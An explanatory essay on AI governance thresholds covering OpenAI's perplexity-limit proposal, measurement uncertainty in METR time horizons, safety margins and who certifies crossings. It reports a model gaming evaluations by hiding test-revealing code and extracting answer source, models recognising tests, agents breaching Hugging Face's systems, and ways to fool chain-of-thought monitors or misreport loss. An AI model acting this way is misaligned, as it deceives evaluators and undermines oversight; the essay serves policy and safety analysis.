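Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 bytes of code (a byte usually stores one letter or symbol). Model A's tokenizer cuts the code into 250 tokens, and its loss is 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Model B's tokenizer cuts it into 200 longer tokens, and its loss is 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. Model B predicts the code better because its total loss is lower. Its loss per token is higher because each token contains more text and is harder to predict.

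If the industry had set a limit of 0.85 per token, Model A would have crossed it and Model B would not have. A developer close to the limit could move further from it just by switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes fixes this, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Model A then scores 0.200 and Model B 0.190. Researchers usually divide again by $\ln 2$ to get bits per byte, here 0.289 and 0.274.

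Microsoft has already published a score comparable with OpenAI's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the MAI-2 Base model, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in his commentary on the proposal. Suleyman said this was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set. Suleyman called that access "a special case" and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte.

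Mowshowitz relays a concern that even OpenAI's own graph may mix two tokenizers, because OpenAI might not have corrected for the new one it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units, and an uncorrected graph would understate the progress since GPT-4.

Bits per byte leaves the choice of test text open. Companies that test on different texts get different scores even for identical models, since novels are harder to predict than code. A single average can also hide uneven progress. A model could get much better at predicting virology papers while its loss on code hardly moved. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a benchmark measuring how well models fit 546 separate domains of text. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of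 GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and says he chose it because OpenAI relies most on the code numbers.

Overlap with the training data is harder to deal with. OpenAI keeps the test code out of training, but its models may still learn from other code by the same engineers, which shares function names and coding habits with the test code. A competitor's model would then score worse on the test even if it were equally good in general.

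OpenAI's code is also private, so outsiders can't repeat the test or search for overlaps. Publishing the code would solve that, but it would then probably end up in later models' training data. A neutral laboratory could keep a secret collection of new texts of many kinds and test every company's base models on it. The companies would have to trust the laboratory with their models.

### Whether a limit on loss would limit surprises

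Pachocki's argument for using perplexity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New abilities come mainly from pretraining. Later training brings out abilities that the base model already has in latent form.
2. Loss on held-out text shows how far pretraining has advanced.
3. As the loss falls, abilities appear that nobody predicted.
4. A limit on loss therefore limits how many surprises people face before they can monitor the models well.

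Pachocki thinks the limit is urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research itself. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model at 0.76, which solved one after another. He thinks deep learning research could see a similar "avalanche" as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up. His colleague Boaz Barak, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, models with a lower loss are better, and better models come up with more clever ideas.

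The most doubtful premise is that new abilities come mainly from pretraining, though it has some support. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* mentioned a paper suggesting that reasoning training helps models apply what they already know more efficiently but adds no new capabilities. Pachocki argued at the time that reasoning models "are rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training".

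But OpenAI's own graph shows that a model's capabilities can change a lot while its loss barely moves. As Mowshowitz reads it, GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was released nearly three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki himself lists among the metric's weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

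Pachocki could reply that GPT-4 already had the latent ability to reason and that OpenAI only brought it out. That may be true, but it doesn't make a limit on loss much more useful. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could still have built and released most of the reasoning models of the next two years without crossing the limit. A limit on loss restricts what later training has to work with, but developers can still bring out abilities that are already there.

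The link between loss and pretraining is much stronger, at least within one company that keeps its test and tokenizer fixed. Here perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous employee of the AI evaluation research organisation METR who was writing in a personal capacity, made this point, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" but was unsure whether it is exactly the right metric. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large training run from smaller ones, so a limit could apply before the run starts.

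It is less clear how far to trust the graph's shape. The graph shows a steep improvement in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measures. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

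Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in response to the graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had foreseen which new abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance. This is a good reason to want a limit, but it also means that nobody can say which limit would be safe. Mowshowitz adds that loss and mathematical ability may have improved together only because everything improves over time. Pachocki's post pairs a stated loss with a particular ability for only three models, which is too few to test that explanation.

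Choosing a value is harder still because the loss has an unknown floor. Part of any text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a new function, so no model can reach a loss of zero. A better model can remove only the part of the loss above this floor. If the floor is 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 out of 0.46, or 13 per cent of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall removes 0.06 out of 0.11, or 55 per cent.

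Pachocki expects that as loss nears its floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow a bigger jump in ability at each step. Developers could set the later limits closer together, but they would have to guess how much closer if they didn't know where the floor was.

### Monitorability as the condition for going further

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could pass the first limit once people can monitor models well enough. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and behaviour. Currently, researchers or another AI model mainly monitor a model by reading its chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage.

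That method may be becoming less useful. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said in November that more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it out. Pachocki expects current ways of auditing models to work less well as the loss falls towards 0.70, and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

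His example of a suitable milestone is "the development of a successor to CoT (chain of thought) monitors". A developer could claim that almost any new tool meets it. A usable milestone would need its own test and passing score. For example, researchers might secretly instruct a model to sabotage 100 of 1,000 programming jobs, and require the monitor to catch at least 95 of them while raising false alarms on no more than 9 of the other 900.

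Even with a precise milestone, researchers can test a monitor only on models that exist, and if everyone has kept to the limit, none of those models is past it. A monitor that works on a model at 0.76 could fail on one at 0.70 that reasons differently or recognises the planted jobs as a test. Small steps between limits would reduce this risk, since each new model would be more like the last, but it is hard to tell which steps are small because the floor is unknown.

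NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman writes that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. He calls this "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

### The gaps in the proposal

Set against the six parts of a threshold clause, OpenAI's proposal looks like this:

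| Part | What OpenAI proposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Perplexity together with other measurements | Which other measurements, and which one counts if they disagree |
| Way of measuring | Loss on held-out text, for which OpenAI uses its own code | A common test text and a unit that suits every tokenizer |
| Value | None | The first limit |
| Decider | None | Who confirms a model's loss, and who confirms that monitoring is good enough |
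| Consequence | Developers stop at the limit until they reach the monitoring milestone | What happens to a developer that doesn't stop |
| Revision | Further limits, which can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve | Who sets the next limit, and on what evidence |

Pachocki offers the window of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not as the missing value. The figures apply to OpenAI's code and tokenizer, so the industry would need a common test before it could discuss a number.

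Any limit would also affect companies differently. If it were 0.72 on OpenAI's test, Microsoft could keep improving its base model from 0.819 while a company already at 0.72 waited. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious developers aren't at a competitive disadvantage. A single limit would prevent rivals from overtaking the leader in pretraining, but the leader would still lose its head start.

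Without an independent verifier, companies would have to trust one another's scores. Developers normally want a low loss, but near a limit they would have a reason to report a high one. A developer could easily raise the loss by flattening the model's probabilities before the test, making the correct tokens look less likely, and then undo the change afterwards without harming the model. The verifier would therefore need access to the base model and to enough of the training records to confirm that it was the right model.

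OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The proposal did not settle on a measure of capability. OpenAI now has one, but the authority does not exist.

Other companies now face calls to publish their figures. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI. Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic and Google to do so, and would at first accept scores that can only be compared among one company's own models. He notes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but says it has not named a concrete alternative metric. The AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin suspects that an unredacted METR report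 on Anthropic already contains similar scores, though he says he has no private information. Anthropic may be silent for legal reasons, since it recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December.

Publishing scores would show whether a company had crossed the limit, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to stop. As OpenAI's proposal stands, a developer that trained past the limit would face no stated penalty and could keep the better model. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. An agreement with no penalty would leave every signatory in much the same position. Altman hopes to build on the White House Accord, under which AI companies agreed to develop safety standards, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called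 for legislation on the day of OpenAI's second statement, as Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported. Democrats' gains in the midterm elections may revive efforts at regulation, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

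## Measurement error and the safety margin

Even if the AI companies agreed on a limit and a penalty for passing it, they could find out when a model had reached the limit only by testing it. Test results are estimates, and for the most capable models they can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Capability also keeps growing while people test and respond, so anyone who wants to be ready at a given level has to act while models are still well below it.

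### Why a score is only an estimate

Suppose a model's true chance of breaching each of the 200 networks in the hypothetical hacking test is 57 per cent. It would then have about a one in five chance of reaching the 60 per cent threshold by luck.

Real tests are often noisier than this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR runs a model on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating success to task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often leaves the result uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,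 METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

A few tasks can change a horizon estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on the full suite, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap is mostly noise from the small set of tasks. The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

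Sampling noise can push a score up or down, but incomplete elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show the most it can do, only pushes it down. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does its elicitation on a small separate set of tasks, where it chooses the software that runs the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends that developers test versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because determined users can often get round refusals. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

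Even a thorough test's results go out of date, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests including a safety margin for these improvements or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

Tests also stop distinguishing between models that score near the maximum. None of the tasks in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Models with true horizons of 50 and 200 hours would both succeed at nearly every task in the suite.

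### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

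METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also calculated the results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The last two columns below add hypothetical thresholds of 40 and 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent range | Crosses 40 hours? | Crosses 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
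| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes | Yes |

A regulator with a 40-hour threshold could therefore conclude from the same test runs that Sol had crossed it or that it hadn't. Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the strict rule, while the lenient rule gave it nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out. One compromise is to discard the cheating attempts, but that left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

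The right rule depends on why the threshold exists. If legislators care about software engineering, copying the answer should count as a failure because the model hasn't done the work. If they care about hacking, breaking into the marking system may be the ability that worries them. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a clause would have to specify those too.

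METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and therefore concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct, but a clause that relied on the time horizon alone would have had no usable measurement.

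### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, each using different software to connect the model to the games.

With the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses this set-up to compare companies on equal terms. The Provider Adapter set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. The table gives Astra's scores at different reasoning settings.

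| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a clause set the threshold at 80 per cent, Astra would fall short of it at every level of effort in the Standard set-up and cross it at every level in the other. The right-hand column also shows that the test has reached its ceiling, since the model scores almost the same with maximum reasoning as with none.

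This is mostly a matter of elicitation. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing scores from different set-ups can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard set-up. That comparison makes Astra's score nearly 13 times Sol's, but the ratio is about 8 when both use the Standard set-up.

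When a model's score depends on the test set-up, the higher score is probably the better guide for a threshold on dangerous abilities, because people who use the model have access to its best features. But if each company could choose its own set-up, a company near the threshold could test its model with the best settings switched off. A clause could prevent this by counting the highest score from any approved set-up and letting outsiders propose new set-ups.

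### Acting too early and acting too late

When the measurement is uncertain, people may change the rules too early or too late. In the hacking example, if the rules change before the capability exists, every developer would have to follow a mandatory standard that nobody needed yet, and the standard might suit the eventual models badly. If the rules change too late, developers sell models that can break into networks while compliance is still voluntary.

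Making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely, so the right point to act depends on how much each would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has passed the limit, $E$ the cost of acting too early and $D$ the cost of acting too late. Acting is the better choice when the expected cost of waiting, $pD$, is greater than the expected cost of acting, $(1-p)E$. This happens when

$$p > \frac{E}{E + D}$$

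If acting too early and acting too late are equally harmful, one should wait until it is more likely than not that the model has passed the limit. If acting too late is nine times as harmful, one should act once that probability reaches 10 per cent.

The Frontier Model Forum favours erring on the early side, because missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running more tests. That argument is convincing when the response is more testing, which takes a few weeks, but less so when the response is to make a standard compulsory and take it away from the people who wrote it, since $E$ is then much larger. Nobody has good figures for $E$ or $D$, and developers and the public would probably choose different ones. Drafters can at least set a lower trigger probability for requiring extra tests than for changing the law.

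### How large the margin should be

The safety margin is the distance between the level at which people act and the level they must not pass unprepared. Suppose that capability doubles every $d$ months and that testing and response take $t$ months. If a model's capability is $A$ when the process starts, the best models will reach $A \times 2^{t/d}$ by the time it ends. For that to equal the limit $L$, people have to act at

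$$A = \frac{L}{2^{t/d}}$$

Suppose the limit is 40 hours on METR's measure, capability doubles every four months and a response takes six months. Capability will grow by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, during the response. People therefore have to start responding at about 14 hours, which leaves a margin of 26 hours.

Six months is not especially slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation, and the hacking clause gives developers 90 days' notice. That leaves about two and a half of the six months to confirm the result, hear objections and repeat the test if necessary.

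The formula so far assumes that people can measure $A$ exactly. If the true value could be up to $k$ times the estimate, they have to divide by $k$ as well:

$$A = \frac{L}{k \times 2^{t/d}}$$

Allowing for METR's typical uncertainty of a factor of two lowers the action level from 14 hours to 7 and widens the margin from 26 hours to 33. For GPT-5.6 Sol under the strict rule, the top of the range was 3.5 times the estimate, which would put the action level at 4 hours.

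The choice of $k$ reflects how much worse it is to act too late than too early. Using the top of a 95 per cent range leaves about a 2.5 per cent chance that the true value is higher still, if one reads the range as a statement of probability. That makes sense if acting too late is 39 times as harmful as acting too early. If it is nine times as harmful, a 10 per cent chance is acceptable. For a range of a factor of two whose errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, accepting a 10 per cent chance gives a $k$ of about 1.6 and an action level of 9 hours.

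The action level depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Doubling time | Testing and response | Act at, with exact measurement | Act at, if the true value could be double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 2 months | 6 months | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 4 months | 18 months | 1.8 hours | 53 minutes |

The last row applies if nobody has written the standard yet, since 18 months is about the shortest time ISO takes to write one. The action level of 1.8 hours is about the horizon that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported for OpenAI's 2025 model o3. To have a new standard ready for a model with a 40-hour horizon, a committee would have had to start when models reached around 1.8 hours.

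The doubling time in the formula is easier to trust than the level of the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to finish each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. In the six-month example, cutting the doubling time by 10 per cent lowers the action level only from 14.1 hours to 12.6. If the true horizons were 2.3 times the estimates, the action level would have to fall to about 6 hours.

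But a well-measured trend can still change. METR spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. If doubling times halved accordingly, from four months to two, the action level would fall to 5 hours. This is only a rough guide, because METR's estimate is about scores on a benchmark index, not time horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

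Capability also jumps with each new model. If regulators test the best models every two months, a new model may pass the action level just after a test, so they should add two months to $t$. In the six-month example, that lowers the action level from 14 hours to 10. The formula also does not work for scores that cannot keep doubling, such as the percentage of networks breached. For those, drafters would have to use earlier models to estimate how far the score is likely to rise in $t$ months.

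The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how much the margin matters. In June, Sol's strict estimate was 11.3 hours. A regulator with a 40-hour limit would have acted if its action level was 7 hours, but not if it was 14. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But a regulator that waited in June would probably have been about a month short of the six months it needed.

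### When the test wears out first

A 40-hour threshold on METR's old suite would have had a worse problem than a thin margin, because the suite could not measure 40 hours. Suppose legislators had adopted the threshold at the end of January 2026, just after METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, METR was reporting that the best models were nearing the limit of what the suite could measure and that its results depended more and more on choices in the analysis. In May, within four months of the law's adoption, it added the warning about measurements above 16 hours, which is less than half the threshold.

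Developers can also make a test less reliable by training for it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its models' measured horizon by training them on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

Practice of this kind can trigger a threshold too soon, while a shortage of hard tasks can hide a real crossing.

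### Several indicators and a rule for replacing tests

A sensible clause could use several indicators rather than rely on one test forever, and it could specify in advance how to replace any that stop being informative. Evaluators already work this way to some extent. METR fell back on other evidence to judge Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days, though it did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

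Using several indicators reduces the risk of error only if the clause specifies how to combine them. Suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a real crossing and a 10 per cent chance of reporting a false one, and their errors are independent. If one positive result is enough, the chance of missing a real crossing falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27 per cent. If all three must be positive, the two figures swap. Requiring at least two positive results makes both about 3 per cent.

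In practice, the errors won't be independent. If nobody has found the best way to run a model, it will underperform on all three tests, and a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. Extra indicators therefore protect better against sampling noise than against incomplete elicitation.

Indicators can also disagree because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. These results suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, while METR's updated chart puts that length at about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's measure badly overstates what AI can do in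 real work, which is messier than tasks a computer can mark. He has a point if the threshold is about automating research, but his argument is weaker if it is about hacking, where an attacker can try many times and often knows at once whether an attempt has worked. If the threshold were set at 40 hours, METR's figure would suggest that the best models are at it, and OpenAI's figures would suggest that they are far below it, so drafters have to decide beforehand which kind of work they care about.

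A test can be replaced, as METR's was in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's staff score them. The staff judged none of them useful, so the task can still register a lot of improvement. But a company could dispute graders' opinions more easily than a computer's marks. METR's title for the update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

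A new test also changes the meaning of the old threshold. When METR enlarged its test suite in January, models' horizons changed mainly because of the new tasks and random noise. The rule should require testers to run both versions on the same models and restate the threshold. If models that scored 10 hours on the old suite score 15 on the new one, a 40-hour threshold should become 60. Testers have to make this comparison while the old test still works, so drafters could require a replacement once the best model passes, say, half of the hardest tasks.

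Replacement rules make a clause more workable, but they can't guarantee a good test will always be available. Between May and November 2026, METR had no reliable way to measure horizons above 16 hours. A clause therefore needs a default for when no valid test exists. If the default is to treat the threshold as crossed, some changes will come too early, but developers will have a reason to help build the next test. If the default is to keep the old rules until someone proves a crossing, developers who prefer those rules will benefit from every month without a valid test.

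## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A clause with a default for broken tests still needs somebody to declare when a test has broken and when a model has crossed the threshold. A model can cross the threshold during training, or later when a user finds a better way to run it, and usually nobody notices. The rules change only when a person or body with the authority makes a finding of crossing, the formal decision that a model has reached the threshold.

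A developer may have a model past the threshold for months before anyone makes a finding, and a regulator may wrongly find that a model has crossed it. In both cases, competitors and customers have to act on whether a finding has been made.

### Three possible deciders

| Decider | Access | Expertise | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything, including unfinished models | Knows best how to get the most out of its own model | A finding delays its product, but also advertises it |
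| An independent panel or auditor | Whatever a contract or the developer allows | Scarce, and often learned at the companies under audit | Depends on who pays and who can choose a different auditor next time |
| A state or treaty body | Whatever the law or treaty compels, plus what it can observe from outside | Has to hire it or borrow it | Answers to voters or to member states, which may be rivals of the party under suspicion |

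In AI, the developer usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests the model has crossed a threshold, but the group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI's top managers then approve or reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI has outsiders test the model's abilities only if it thinks the model needs deeper testing and it can find suitable evaluators.

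At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company oversees these decisions. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* reports that the committee can halt a release under agreements with state attorneys general. Under the same agreements, directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, regards this as the most important concession in the agreements.

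It is hard to know how much this protects a finding from commercial pressure. Tyler Whitmer, the guest in the 80,000 Hours interview, worries that the committee's four volunteer directors may lack the will to use their power. The two boards also overlap heavily. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was also to sit on the company's board, although one of them was due to leave the company's board within a year.

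### How sure the decider has to be

Suppose the hacking clause applied when a model's true success rate, rather than its score on the day, crossed 60 per cent. A model breaches 112 of the 200 networks, or 56 per cent, so the 95 per cent range for its true rate runs from about 49 to 63 per cent. Because that range includes 60 per cent, the Institute couldn't show that the model had crossed the threshold, and the developer couldn't show that it hadn't. The standard would therefore stay voluntary if the Institute had the burden of proof, but become compulsory if the developer had it.

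With 200 networks, the two rules disagree on every result from about 107 to 133 breaches. A rule based only on whether the threshold was more likely than not to have been crossed would switch at 120. With 2,000 networks, the range of disagreement would shrink from 13 percentage points to about 4, but a bigger test would not help if the testers had failed to bring out the model's full capability.

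That kind of failure makes a negative finding especially hard to prove. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Taken literally, this means no test can show that a model lacks an ability, so a "cannot rule out" rule would eventually apply to every strong model. OpenAI avoids this by accepting less than proof. Its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold if the automated tests stay below their preset scores.

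Whoever decides can also require different levels of evidence for different consequences. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, but requires much more before it relaxes them. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own only if it can "rigorously confirm" what happened, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the competitor. That finding would concern another company's model, to which OpenAI has far less access than to its own.

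OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applies a strict version of the same idea to individual alarms. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule works because a pause is easy to reverse.

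### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI used both standards on GPT-6 Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

| Date | Position on Astra | What OpenAI did |
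|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
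| 1 September | Meets Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first |

Most of the precautions therefore came before the formal finding, though not all of them were responses to the threshold. Earlier in the summer, agents running on OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause mainly to that incident.

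The evidence became much stronger between the two dates. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

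A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published examples mostly cover one browser, its engine and one operating system, so somebody had to infer, reasonably, that Astra could do the same to many others. But under a governance threshold, a competitor facing new rules because of Astra could argue that OpenAI had shown this for "some" systems, not "many". The competitor would find it harder to dispute the August position, which required only that the possibility remain open.

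The timing also mattered under OpenAI's own framework, which requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. If this duty began when Astra became Critical, OpenAI may have had to stop the smaller-scale work that it continued in August. If it began with the finding, there was little left to halt, because by 1 September the new controls were in place and the large run had restarted. The published facts fit both a cynical reading, that OpenAI waited to make the finding until it would cause little disruption, and a more charitable one, that the looser August standard had already achieved the purpose of the halt.

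OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the finding, and it was revising the framework at the same time. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI had promised on 7 August to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but its September announcement names no outside body that had confirmed the finding.

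### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows what happens when a second party has a lot of money at stake in whether a threshold has been crossed. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

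OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat and Fortune (2024) quote a page on OpenAI's structure, since rewritten, that described AGI as "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". A few directors could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's best technology by deciding that it was AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

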